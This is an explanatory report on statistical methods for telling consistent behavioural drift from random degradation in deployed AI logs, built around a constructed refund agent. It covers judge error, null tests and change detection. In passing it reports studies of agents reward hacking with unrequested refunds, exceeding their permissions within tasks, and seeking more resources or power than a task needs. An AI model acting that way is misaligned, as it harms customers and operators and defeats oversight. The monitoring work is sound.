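# Telling directional behavioral drift from random degradation in the logs of deployed AI systems

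## What has to be told apart, and why the logs do not show it directly

Companies that deploy AI systems keep logs of what those systems do, and the logs sometimes show a change over weeks or months. The system may have begun to lean consistently one way, such as giving customers more than the rules allow. It may be making more mistakes of every sort. Or it may work as before while its users, or the method of grading it, have changed. Each case needs a different remedy. Rolling back a healthy system because its grader became stricter gains nothing, and an operator who mistakes a consistent lean for general unreliability will look for the wrong fault. Quality-control statistics, software monitoring and experiments on the goals of AI agents each help answer part of the question, but no standard test covers all of it.

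### Five explanations for one number

Suppose a shop uses an agent, a language model that acts through software tools, to handle refunds. Its instructions tell it to pay back exactly what the shop's written policy allows. In March it breaks that instruction in 2% of logged interactions, and in April in 4%. (The case and its figures are constructed.)

The agent may have begun to favor generous refunds, which would be directional drift. Or it may have become less reliable and now overpays some customers, underpays others and mixes up a few orders, which would be random degradation. The agent may also be unchanged while more customers bring complicated disputes, which it always handled badly. That would be an input shift, a change in what users or the environment send to the system. Or the judge may have become stricter. The judge is a second language model that marks each conversation, since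 few shops could read thousands by hand.

The last possible explanation is chance. With 500 interactions a month, the rise is from 10 violations to 20. If the true rate were 3% in both months, a gap of ten or more would still appear in about 8% of such comparisons. With 5,000 interactions a month, the same rise would be from 100 violations to 200, which would almost never happen by chance. More data can therefore rule out chance, but it doesn't help distinguish between the other four explanations.

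### What a log holds

A full deployment log stores the inputs, outputs and tool calls from real use, along with the versions and settings in force. Real logs can hold much less. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardizes monitoring data, has published a convention for recording calls to generative models, which is still in development. *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* requires the type of operation, the provider's name and, where available, the name of the requested model. It recommends recording the name of the model that answered, the sampling settings and the number of tokens (the word pieces a model reads and writes). Messages, system instructions and tool definitions are all opt-in, partly because messages are likely to contain personal data. An operator who keeps the defaults might learn that April's answers came from the same model as before and were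 longer, but could not read them or check whether a colleague had edited the instructions.

Even a complete log is mostly text, which someone has to turn into numbers. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) describes each interaction as a prompt, a response and any feedback that follows, then reduces it to one score, so that months of use become a single sequence. The scores depend on one another because users react to earlier answers and tools feed results back in. The 8% figure above is for independent interactions. If violations come in clusters, chance produces wide gaps more than 8% of the time.

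### The logged average as a sum

A behavior score is a number for one behavior in one logged interaction: here, 1 if the agent breaks the instruction and 0 if it keeps it. The shop's 2% and 4% are averages of such scores. Sort the interactions into kinds of input, write *p* for the share of each kind in the log and *s* for the average behavior score on it, and the logged average is

average = Σ (p × s)

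where the sum runs over all kinds. March serves as the baseline, the fixed earlier period or model version with which later behavior is compared. With 0 for the baseline and 1 for the later period, the change is

change = Σ (p₁ − p₀) × s₀ + Σ p₁ × (s₁ − s₀)

The left-hand sum is the effect of changed inputs, and the right-hand sum is the effect of changed scores on the same kind of input. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) uses this split for predictive models in settings such as hospitals. There, the model stays fixed and the relation between inputs and true outcomes changes, but the algebra is the same when the system itself changes.

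Suppose the shop's log contains only routine requests and disputes. Three quite different Aprils then produce the same 4%:

| Constructed case | Share of disputes | Score on routine requests | Score on disputes | Logged average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March baseline | 10% | 1% | 11% | 2% |
| April, inputs changed | 30% | 1% | 11% | 4% |
| April, agent changed | 10% | 1% | 31% | 4% |
| April, judge changed | 10% | 3% | 13% | 4% |

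Directional drift and random degradation share a row because both change *s*, and the average can't be used to tell them apart. A stricter judge also changes *s*, since *s* measures the judge's marks and not what the agent did. Chance makes the measured values vary around the true values of *p* and *s*, which all stay the same.

The judge needs its own row because, as *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) points out, it is usually itself a model behind a provider's interface, where it can change without notice. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) describes a test that replaced one version of Mistral-Small with the next as a judge of proposals and kept everything else fixed. Turnover in the selected top 30% was 59%, and the new judge gave 93% of the proposals the same score.

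Changed inputs can be just as misleading. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran email agents with and without memory of earlier emails through 1,867 messages from one mailbox at the energy company Enron, dating from the months before its collapse. Cumulative violations climbed for both agents. A cumulative count can never fall, so this is weak evidence about the rate of violations. But the emails were becoming more frequent and more sensitive, and anyone who had logged only the agent with memory could easily have blamed the memory for the increase.

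The split between inputs and behavior also depends on the weighting. If disputes grow to 30% of traffic and the violation rate on them rises to 31%, the average violation rate rises eight points to 10%. The formula assigns two of those points to inputs and six to behavior. Weighting the change in behavior by the old shares instead assigns six to inputs and two to behavior. Both versions are valid, so an analyst has to choose the weighting in advance. The average can also stay the same when behavior changes. If disputes shrink to 5% of traffic while the violation rate on them rises to 21%, the average is still 2%.

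Some requests are of a kind that did not appear in March, so they have no baseline score. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) compares behavior only on inputs common to both periods and gives rare or unseen inputs a separate term. Coarse categories cause a related problem. If disputes get harder but are still counted as disputes, the shift in inputs will look like a change in the agent.

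### Directional drift and random degradation

Directional drift is a lasting change in behavior on comparable inputs in which the changed outcomes shift in the same direction. Random degradation is a loss of reliability in which the changed outcomes scatter in no particular direction. Both lower a quality score, so a falling score does not show which one has occurred.

The shop's agent handles 5,000 interactions a month and commits 100 more violations in April than in March. If 95 of the additional violations are overpayments, the agent has drifted toward overpaying. If overpayments and underpayments are about equal, its performance has probably just degraded randomly. Each violation scores 1 either way, so the two cases can't be told apart from a log that keeps the scores but not the amounts. Random errors don't always split evenly, though. Where the policy allows a full refund on nearly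 every request, random errors in the amount will mostly be underpayments.

A directional change in a model's answers can look like a general decline in quality. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou gave two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 the same 1,000 numbers, half of them prime and half composite, and asked which were prime. Accuracy fell from 84.0% for the March version to 51.1% for the June version, about what random guessing would achieve, but the June version answered "composite" about 99% of the time. On a set of 500 primes alone, accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, while a test using only composites would have made the June version look nearly perfect.

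In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that a change in behavior is not the same as a loss of capability. The first version of the study had tested only primes. They added 500 composites without small factors and found that the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always "composite", while neither actually tested for divisors. The 84.0% probably comes partly from easier composites, such as even numbers, which the March version classified correctly. In their view, fine-tuning had switched the model's default answer. The episode is therefore a fair example of directional change but a poor example of a model losing an ability.

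The literature also uses "drift" for several other things. *Agent Drift* (2026) applies it to degradation in general, and its figures, such as a median onset after 73 interactions, come from simulation. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) uses it to mean that an agent exceeds its permissions within a task. Among tasks where this happened at least once, it happened in about 83–86% of repeated runs on average. A fault this consistent may have been there since the first day, so its consistency alone does not show that the agent's behavior changed over time.

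### What a direction does not imply

A directional change is goal-consistent only if it varies with circumstances as the pursuit of some goal would predict. GPT-4's shift toward calling numbers composite was directional, but nobody supposes that it preferred composite numbers. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), a study of agents that accumulate experience, describes a service agent that offers refunds nobody asked for. It classes this as reward hacking, in which the agent pursues a good rating instead of the task. If the agent overpaid mainly when a customer rating was to follow, that pattern would fit the pursuit of good ratings. If it overpaid by the same margin whatever the circumstances, a fault in a pricing tool would explain the overpayment equally well. Researchers make a related distinction between failures of goal and failures of capability.

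Calling a change intentional is a further claim about the model's planning or what its developers wanted, and interaction logs alone cannot settle either question. A directional change also need not be harmful. If an agent stops underpaying customers, its behavior has changed in a definite direction, and the shop may welcome the change. In the prime-number test, the older GPT-3.5's answers also moved in a definite direction, from 49.6% correct in March to 76.2% in June.

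### How a deployed system can change

A product name covers several parts, and any of them can change while the name stays the same:

- The provider can install new weights, the numbers that training sets inside a model.
- Fine-tuning, a cheaper round of further training, can shift behavior without a new model.
- Someone can edit the system prompt (the standing instructions), or alter the surrounding software: the tools, the document search, the rules on refusals.
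- Reasoning settings control how long a model works before it answers. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about its coding assistant to a lowered setting of this kind, a bug that discarded earlier reasoning, and a line in the system prompt.
- Stored memory carries material from one task into later ones. When Al-Tawaha and colleagues held the test messages fixed and let only the memory grow, violations due to memory typically rose, reaching roughly 30–50% on simulated office work for designs that searched widely through old material. Those are rates on chosen test messages, not estimates for ordinary use. Memory can also cost reliability: *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) describes an agent that became worse at the very problems from which it had built its memory.
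- A long context, the text that a model has before it within one session, can change behavior with no edit to the system at all.

Behavior can drift over a long context through several mechanisms. The *Technical Report* (2025) on goal drift in language model agents found evidence that agents become more prone to copying patterns as their context grows. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that recent models held to their goal under pressure in simulated stock trading, but often drifted when their context contained the history of a weaker agent that had drifted. Software that summarizes a long session to save space may also delete a rule, which *Governance Decay* (2026) distinguishes from a model giving too little weight to a rule that is still there. Plotting scores by position within the session may reveal these effects, all of which a plot by calendar date can miss.

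### The state of monitoring, and the order of work

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 800-4, draws on three workshops held in April and May 2025, with over 250 participants, and on a review of 87 papers. It describes best practices, validated methods and even common terminology in the field as "nascent". It lists the detection of performance degradation and drift as a barrier, under a single heading that does not separate the two. It supports that entry with only one cited paper on shifts in data and questions from attendees, such as how to detect that a model has become stale. Participants also lacked agreed baselines and reliable correct answers to check outputs against. The report describes logs as fragmented, because when the parts of a system run separately,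 it is hard to combine their records into one account of what happened. It collects difficulties but tests no methods, and its literature search ended in June 2025, so it does not cover the experiments of the following year.

There is no standard procedure, but one reasonable order of work starts with scoring, because a judge with unknown error makes every later step doubtful. The next step is to set up an alarm for the change point, the time at which the distribution of a behavior score changes. Operators look at their dashboards daily, and repeated looking makes false alarms more likely. An e-process is a running measure of evidence that operators can check at every step without raising the chance of a false alarm above a set limit.

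After an alarm, the investigator first rules out changes in the inputs and in the judge. Replay runs the same stored inputs through two versions of the system, so the outputs can be compared pair by pair. A null test compares two samples from an unchanged system to show how much apparent drift is noise. Once these checks are done, the investigator can ask whether the changed outcomes lean one way and measure error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variation between repeated attempts rather than from a consistent wrong answer. If a lean remains after these checks, the investigator asks whether it serves a goal and looks for the part that changed. A verdict of "no drift" needs its own evidence, because an alarm can also fail to go off when there is too little data.

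## Turning logs into scores whose error is known

Every later test compares scores from one period with scores from another, so an operator needs records detailed enough to explain a difference and scores with a known margin of error. The margin of error is especially neglected in practice. Rao and colleagues quote a workshop participant who called measuring and recording uncertainty "extremely important and underappreciated, in fact, ignored".

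### What each record has to carry

For the shop's refund agent, a gap in any of seven fields leaves a particular question open:

| Field | Question that stays open without it |
|---|---|
| Model version, as the provider returned it | Did the provider replace the model under an unchanged name? |
| System prompt version | Did the model change, or did a colleague edit its instructions? |
| Software version | Did the agent ignore the refund policy, or did the surrounding program cut it from the context? |
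| Reasoning setting | Did the model change, or did someone shorten the time it works before answering? |
| Tools, and what they returned | Did the agent choose to overpay, or did a pricing tool supply a wrong amount? |
| Kind of task | Did behavior change, or did disputes become a larger share of traffic? |
| Session identifier | Do 20 violations come from 20 conversations, or from one that went badly wrong? |

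Public chat logs show why such fields matter. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used two collections of real conversations to estimate how often users leave after a chatbot refuses a request. WildChat stores the exact model version and the sampling settings, so Kireyev could confirm that at least 99.7% of the conversations in each group came from a single version and at least 99.6% ran at the same temperature, the setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of words. LMSYS-Chat-1M let users adjust the temperature but did not record their choices, so nobody can rule out temperature as the cause of a difference between two groups of its chats.

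The reasoning setting is easy to overlook. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned a small open model on medical advice that was 75% harmful, then tested whether it would take more resources or power than a task needed. With reasoning on, it did no worse than a model trained only on correct advice, but with reasoning off, it gave the acceptable answer 30 percentage points less often. If a log doesn't record the setting, switching reasoning on or off would look like a change of model.

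### Four ways to score

An outcome check compares the result with a fact outside the conversation. The check can be a unit test for code, which is a small program that tests whether the code does what it should, or a query that compares each refund with the written policy. Outcome checks take few resources to run and give the same answer every time. However, they cover only what someone thought to check, and many conversations have no outside fact to compare with.

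Pattern matching searches the text for fixed phrases. It also gives the same result every time it runs on the same text, but it detects only what the model wrote, not whether the model did what the words describe. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) searched a large set of chatbot answers for signs of evidence. Among answers that made a checkable claim, 31.9% contained phrases that invoke research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33% contained a web address. A monitor that scored every answer with such a phrase as sourced would be wrong most of the time.

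A language-model judge can take account of meaning. Biswas and Lin used a language model to label 489,283 user replies according to whether the user accepted, checked or challenged the answer. A human coder then agreed with the model on 89% of 200 replies it had labeled as checking and 92% of 200 it had labeled as challenging. These figures measure precision, the share of flagged cases that are real. Nobody reviewed the replies that the model had not flagged, so the check could not measure recall, the share of real cases that the model flags.

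A judge with high precision can still miss many violations, and reviewing a small sample of unflagged conversations may not reveal them. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a judge flags 100 of 10,000 conversations, 90 of them correctly, and misses another 100 violations. Its precision is 90%, but its recall is only 47%. The missed violations make up about 1% of the unflagged conversations, so a reviewer who reads 200 of those at random would expect to find two and has a 13% chance of finding none.

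Human labels are the reference for the other methods, although people also disagree about labels. Biswas and Lin had only one coder, so they could not measure how often a second coder would have chosen the same labels.

### What judge errors do to a rate

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work out how a judge's mistakes distort an average. Applied to violations, sensitivity is the share of real violations that the judge flags (the same as recall), and specificity is the share of clean conversations that it passes. With a true violation rate of θ,

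measured rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

and solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

A hypothetical judge flags 90% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of clean conversations. If 0.4% of conversations contain violations, it flags 1.36% of all conversations, and if 0.9% do, it flags 1.80%. In both cases most of the flags are false.

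The correction works only if the operator knows the judge's error rates accurately, which takes many labels when the behavior is rare. If humans review 300 clean conversations and find that the judge wrongly flagged three, the 95% interval for the false-flag rate runs from about 0.3% to 2.9%, far too wide to correct a rate below 1%. Sensitivity is even harder to estimate. In an example from Anglin (2026), *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, a sensitivity of 88% estimated from 30 real examples has an interval of 71.9% to 95.5%. If the true rate of the behavior is 0.4%, a random sample would need about 7,500 conversations to contain 30 examples. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses a small human-labeled set and a large judge-labeled set to test whether a failure rate exceeds a limit, accounting for the uncertainty in the judge's error rates.

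A judge's errors matter less when comparing two periods, because errors it makes equally in both largely cancel out. In the constructed case, the real rise of 0.5 points appears as a rise of about 0.45. But even an unchanged judge may grade one version of a system more accurately than another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology questions. The first was actually 4.8 points more accurate, but correcting the judge's scores with one set of error rates for both models gave an estimate that it was 33 points less accurate, with an interval that excluded zero. A method that starts from human labels for each model and uses the judge only to refine them got the sign right but put the gap at about 15 points. An operator should therefore have people label a sample from each period, and make weaker claims if the labels show that the judge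 is inaccurate.

The choice of judge adds an error that more data does not reduce. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three judges score 141 responses to safety prompts. Differences between the judges' averages accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the final score, and disagreements over particular responses for another 16.7%. In this test and one on political ideology, ordinary standard errors were 53–70% smaller than the corrected ones. These figures probably overstate the problem for drift, because if one judge is stricter than another by a constant amount, the difference cancels when March is compared with April. Disagreements over particular responses cancel less completely, but scoring part of the log with a second judge will reveal them. In Kireyev's logs, two judges agreed on 89% of the responses that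 both had labeled.

### Signed scores and a list fixed in advance

The shop could record the direction of the refund agent's errors by scoring each refund +1 for an overpayment, −1 for an underpayment and 0 if correct, and storing the amount alongside. If the agent makes 150 overpayments and 50 underpayments in April, the signed total is +100, and if it makes 100 of each, the total is zero. The count of violations is 200 in both cases. The shop should keep both the signed total and the count, because the signed total can stay at zero while the agent becomes much less reliable.

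When a behavior can't be measured as an amount, the score should include the answer as well as its grade. In the prime-number test of GPT-4, a column recording "prime" or "composite" would have shown at once that the model had switched answers. Kaplan's classifier labeled replies about resources as seeking them, declining them or hedging, but the headline rate counted only declining as acceptable. A fall in that rate could mean more hedging or more seeking, so the log should also record the category.

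The list of behaviors also has to be written before anyone looks at the data. An analyst who tests 20 unchanged and unrelated behaviors at the 5% level has a 64% chance of finding at least one false change. Testing each at 0.25% lowers the overall chance to about 5% but requires more data. Picking out the largest change afterwards also exaggerates its size. Kaplan's preliminary run covered seven kinds of behavior, and one of the two with the clearest shifts showed a drop of about 18 points, which shrank to 12 with new questions.

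The judge's model version and prompt belong on the list too. Messing cites work by Baumann and colleagues in which a malicious analyst could reverse the sign of 68% of significant effects just by choosing among models and prompts.

A fixed list will miss behaviors that nobody foresaw. One remedy is to set aside a random part of the log, read it freely, add whatever looks suspicious to the list, and test those additions on the rest. Biswas and Lin similarly revised their phrases by inspecting matches, then froze them before modeling how users responded.

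### The null test, step by step

For a system that the operator can run again, the null test goes as follows:

1. Freeze one version of the system, including its prompt, tools and settings, and choose a few hundred stored inputs from the baseline.
2. Run every input twice, in separate sessions. Give the agent copies of any tools that would move real money or send real messages.
3. Shuffle the two sets of outputs together and score them, without telling the judge which run each came from.
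4. Subtract one run's average score from the other's. The true difference is zero, so whatever remains is noise.
5. Repeat this for every behavior on the list and on several days. A real change has to stand out from the spread of these differences. About one 95% interval in twenty should exclude zero, and if many more do, the intervals are too narrow.
6. Score one set of outputs a second time, to find out how much of the noise comes from the judge.

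Kaplan ran such a test on 40 combinations of model and settings, each of which answered 180 questions twice. The two averages typically differed by about 3 percentage points, and the interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, as chance would predict. The classifier gave the same label 98.5% of the time when it rescored 600 replies. The classifier accounted for only 2–16% of the variability in comparisons, so more questions would improve precision more than a better classifier would. The unmodified model's scores also varied by up to about 3 points between servers, so there is reason to spread runs over several days. The models were small and the questions were written for the test, so each team has to measure its own margin of error.

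Rerunning the same inputs doesn't capture the noise that comes from having different customers each month. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls this data noise, and it calls the variation in a model's answers to the same question prediction noise. The shop can include both by comparing two weeks within the baseline.

Wang also shows that comparing two models on the same questions makes smaller differences detectable. On a set of 164 programming problems, two models of middling accuracy must differ by 11 points to be distinguishable without pairing, by 8 points with pairing, and by 2–4 points if the analyst also averages repeated answers. These results come from tests with right and wrong answers, and may not carry over to other behavior. Most inputs in an ordinary log occur only once, so pairing requires replaying them. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) earlier argued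 that evaluations are experiments and need the same statistics, and Wang adopts its method of estimating variance.

### How much unchanged models vary

In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) measured how often unchanged models alter their wording. The paper uses "drift" to mean variation between repeated runs, not change over time. Nicholson tested GPT-4o mini through its provider's interface and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a local machine. The prompts fell into five categories, from loosely worded summaries to tasks with strict rules. Nicholson ran each prompt 20 or 30 times, at temperatures of 0 and 0.7, and also tried reworded prompts and prompts that contained the previous answer.

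The main measure is the number of distinct answers divided by the number of runs. Nicholson also calculated word overlap, where 1 means that two answers use the same set of words:

| Model and temperature | Distinct answers, same prompt | Word overlap, same prompt | Distinct answers, reworded prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, 0 | 0.240 | 0.893 | 0.572 |
| Llama 8B, 0 | 0.093 | 0.966 | 0.274 |
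| GPT-4o mini, 0.7 | 0.987 | 0.518 | 1.000 |
| Llama 8B, 0.7 | 0.987 | 0.471 | 1.000 |

The measure cannot reach zero, because identical answers still count as one distinct answer. Thirty identical answers score 0.033, and twenty score 0.05. Llama's 0.093 therefore means two or three versions of the text per prompt, not that 9% of runs deviated. Nicholson reads GPT-4o mini's 0.240 as different output "roughly one quarter of the time", but the measure does not establish this, because seven distinct answers give about the same score whether one is common and six are rare or all seven are equally common.

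The study counts only words, so it would treat two refund decisions with the same result as different if they were phrased differently. At a temperature of 0.7, nearly every answer is worded in a new way, so a change in wording is almost no evidence of drift. The decisions themselves can vary much less. Kaplan notes that in the 2023 comparison of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 versions, the same version gave conflicting answers to 2.8% and 7.0% of repeated questions.

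Agents can be far less consistent. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) measured the intraclass correlation, here the share of score variance that comes from differences between tasks rather than between repeated attempts at the same task. On GAIA, a test of agents, it ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 across models. At 0.30, about 70% of the variance comes from the agent's inconsistency, so a single run of each task is a poor guide to what the agent usually does.

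### Turns in one session are not independent

If the refund agent misreads the policy in the second turn of a session, it may repeat the mistake in the next eight turns. Those nine violations would be weaker evidence than nine that occurred independently.

Schessl's *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (2026) examined 202 conversations with 11,639 pairs of turns. With every turn treated as independent, 81 associations between text measures and labels of manipulation looked significant. After a correction for dependence between turns, 34 of them (42%) were no longer significant. The correlation between neighboring turns ranged from 0.06 for measures of momentary change to 0.93 for running totals. At 0.93, the 11,639 pairs carried about as much information as 435 independent ones. Only five people produced the conversations, so the 42% may not hold elsewhere, but treating turns as independent will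 usually overstate significance.

The remedy is to resample whole sessions. The analyst randomly draws as many sessions as the original log contains, with replacement, keeps every turn in each, and recalculates the average. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the averages gives an interval that allows for dependence within sessions. If customers return often, the analyst should resample customers instead. In one group of Kireyev's chats, refusals seemed to make users more likely to continue, which Kireyev traced to persistent users who kept retrying the refused request.

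Dependence also determines how much data an operator needs. Kaplan asks whether a rise in bad behavior from 0.4% to 0.9% is real. For independent conversations, the number needed in each period is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates, 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a real change, at 80%. The answer is about 4,050 conversations per period, which would contain only about 16 violations before the rise and 36 after it. That assumes perfect scoring. With the constructed judge that flags 90% of violations and 1% of clean conversations, the number triples to about 12,300.

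Suppose next that the shop scores ten turns in each session, and that scores within a session have a correlation of 0.2. The standard correction multiplies the number of turns by

1 + ρ(*B* − 1) = 1 + 0.2 × 9 = 2.8

where ρ is the correlation and *B* the number of scored turns per session. With perfect scoring, the shop now needs about 11,340 turns, or 1,134 sessions, in each period. An analyst who stopped at 4,050 turns and treated them as independent would raise a false alarm about 24% of the time instead of 5%. Tested correctly, the same data would reveal the real rise only about 39% of the time. (All these figures are constructed.)

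### Sampling, rare behavior and privacy

Kireyev's automated labels cost about $0.30 per 1,000 conversations, so labeling 4,050 would cost about $1.20, although long agent sessions would cost more. Human labels are the main expense, so the shop should collect them only for a sample. It should draw whole sessions at random within each kind of task, using the same rules in both periods.

A simple random sample will contain few examples of a rare behavior, so Kireyev oversampled conversations to which an automatic content filter gave a risk score above 0.01. This finds more cases, but the results describe risky conversations rather than ordinary traffic. To recover the overall rate, the shop has to sample the other conversations too and weight each group by its true share of traffic. If reviewers read every flagged session and one in 50 of the others, each violation among the others counts as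 50. A handful of these violations can dominate the estimate, and the uncertainty interval has to include this added error. The filter also has to stay fixed, or a change in the filter will look like a change in the agent.

Privacy limits what the shop can keep. Rao and colleagues describe a trade-off between privacy and detail, because timestamps and activity records may identify a person even when the identifier itself reveals nothing. As a compromise, the shop can keep the scores and a scrambled customer identifier but delete the text. Kireyev released labels, risk scores and numerical summaries of prompts without the text, along with keys that link them to the original collections.

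Once the shop deletes March's text, nobody can score it again with April's judge or find the direction of errors that were recorded only as errors. The shop should therefore score the direction of each error before it deletes anything and, where the law and its promises to customers allow, keep a small random sample of full sessions from each period. It also has to scramble identifiers the same way in every period. If the method changes every month, a customer who returns the next month will appear to be a different person, and the analyst will overestimate how much independent evidence the log contains.

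## Raising an alarm when behavior changes

Once the shop has reliable scores, it wants to learn of a change soon after it happens. Waiting for monthly figures can delay this by weeks, but running an ordinary significance test every day will eventually raise an alarm even if the agent never changes.

This section uses one constructed example throughout. The refund agent breaks its instruction in 2% of conversations, then the rate doubles to 4% at a time the shop doesn't know. The shop handles 5,000 conversations a month, or about 167 a day. The calculations assume perfect scoring and independent conversations until the part on dependence.

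### Why a daily significance test fails

A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the analyst runs it once, on an amount of data fixed in advance. If the analyst runs it on each day's conversations, about 18 false alarms a year can be expected. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, therefore calls a false alarm within the year almost certain. Testing all the data collected so far each time is only a little better. False alarms build up more slowly because successive tests share data, but the chance of at least one is still about 25% by the twentieth test and approaches certainty as testing continues. Rolling windows have the same problem. In Li's experiments, one rolling-window test raised false alarms on 75% of the streams without drift.

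The shop could run each daily test at a much stricter level, 0.014%, which keeps the chance of a false alarm in a year to 5%. But a day at the doubled rate would then set off the alarm only about 2% of the time. Each test uses only that day's data, so evidence from earlier days is lost.

### CUSUM

The statistician E. S. Page published a method in 1954 that keeps that evidence. It is called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. Each conversation receives a number ℓ, the logarithm of how much more probable its outcome is at the changed rate than at the baseline rate:

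- violation: ℓ = log(0.04 / 0.02) = +0.693
- clean conversation: ℓ = log(0.96 / 0.98) = −0.0206

CUSUM adds these numbers up but never lets the sum fall below zero. With *W* for the sum after *n* conversations,

*W*ₙ = max(0, *W*ₙ₋₁ + ℓₙ), starting from *W*₀ = 0

and the alarm goes off when *W* reaches a threshold *b*.

One violation raises the sum by 0.693, and about 34 clean conversations bring it back down. At the baseline rate, a violation occurs every 50 conversations on average, so the sum usually returns to zero before the next one. At 4%, a violation occurs every 25 conversations on average, and the sum climbs. The average step is −0.0063 before the change and +0.0079 after it. Without the floor at zero, months of good behavior would push the sum far below zero, and later violations would have to make up the difference before the sum could reach the threshold.

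The threshold decides how often false alarms occur. The usual measure is the average run length, the average number of conversations until an alarm when nothing has changed. A threshold of log(100,000), or about 11.5, keeps this at 100,000 or more, which is 20 months of the shop's traffic. The delay after a real change is roughly the threshold divided by the average upward step:

11.5 / 0.0079 ≈ 1,450 conversations

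That delay is about nine days, during which the agent commits about 58 violations instead of the usual 29. Each tenfold increase in the guaranteed run length adds about 290 conversations to the delay. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the same trade-off between delay and false alarms with a small shift in an average after observation 500. A threshold of 2 detects the shift 60 observations after it occurs, while a threshold of 1 gives a false alarm at observation 112.

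In 1971 Gary Lorden proved that CUSUM comes close to the shortest possible worst-case delay for a given average run length. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, describes this result as the first of its kind. The proof assumes that the analyst knows the rates before and after the change, which a shop rarely does. If the rate rises only to 3%, a CUSUM built for 4% needs about 6,000 conversations to raise an alarm, more than four times as many as when the rate rises to 4%.

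An error in the baseline is worse, since any steady rate above about 2.9% makes this sum drift upward. Suppose the shop had estimated its 2% from 10 violations in only 500 conversations. The 95% interval would run from about 1.0% to 3.6%, so the true rate could have been 3% all along. In that case, CUSUM would soon raise an alarm even though the agent had not changed.

### Evidence as a bet

An e-process measures evidence in the same way that a gambler's winnings would. Imagine a gambler who bets against the claim that the violation rate is still 2%, starting with one dollar. A violation doubles the money, and a clean conversation multiplies it by about 0.98 (exactly, 0.96/0.98). If the claim is true, the game is fair, because the average multiplier is

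0.02 × 2 + 0.98 × (0.96 / 0.98) = 1

Ville's inequality, a theorem from 1939, implies that in a fair game the dollar has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever growing to $20. The shop can therefore check the balance after every conversation, indefinitely, and raise an alarm if it reaches $20, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm. If the rate doubles just as the betting starts, the balance reaches $20 after about 380 conversations.

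If the gambler starts betting long before the change, almost all of the money is gone when the change comes. Over 5,000 conversations at the baseline rate, the gambler typically has 100 doublings and 4,900 small losses, leaving about 0.00000000000002 dollars. If the rate then doubles, the gambler needs about 4,000 conversations to win back the original dollar and about 4,400 in total to reach 20 dollars.

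Farran's remedy is to divide the dollar among gamblers who start at different times. The first gets 1/2, the second 1/6, the third 1/12, and the gambler who starts at conversation *t* gets 1/(*t*(*t* + 1)). The shares add up to one dollar, so the 5% limit still holds. Late starters receive very little, however. The one who begins at conversation 5,001 has about a 25-millionth of a dollar and needs roughly 2,500 conversations to turn it into 20. (Farran designed the method to monitor the calibration of forecasts; the application to refunds is constructed.)

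Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, give every new gambler a full dollar instead. An e-detector combines the wealth of gamblers who start at each successive conversation, either as a total or as the wealth of the richest. With *L* for the latest multiplier, 2 or 0.98, the two versions are

total: *M*ₙ = *L*ₙ × (*M*ₙ₋₁ + 1)

richest: *M*ₙ = *L*ₙ × max(*M*ₙ₋₁, 1)

The logarithm of the second is essentially CUSUM, so Page's method is also a bet that keeps restarting. After *n* conversations the gamblers have received a total of *n* dollars, and in a fair game their expected total is at most *n* dollars. If behavior doesn't change, an alarm set at 100,000 dollars therefore takes at least 100,000 conversations on average to go off.

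The delay no longer depends on how long the agent behaved well beforehand, but the guarantee is weaker because a false alarm will eventually occur. The average could also hide a cluster of early false alarms. Ramdas (2026) rules this out in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* by proving that the chance of a false alarm within the first *t* observations is at most *t* divided by the threshold. For the shop, that chance is at most 5% in the first month.

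| Constructed case | Limit on false alarms | Delay if the rate doubles at once | Delay if it doubles after 5,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gambler, alarm at 20 | 5% chance, ever | 380 | 4,400 |
| Dollar divided among start times, alarm at 20 | 5% chance, ever | 470 | 2,500 |
| CUSUM, threshold 11.5 | One per 100,000 conversations, on average | 1,450 | 1,450 |

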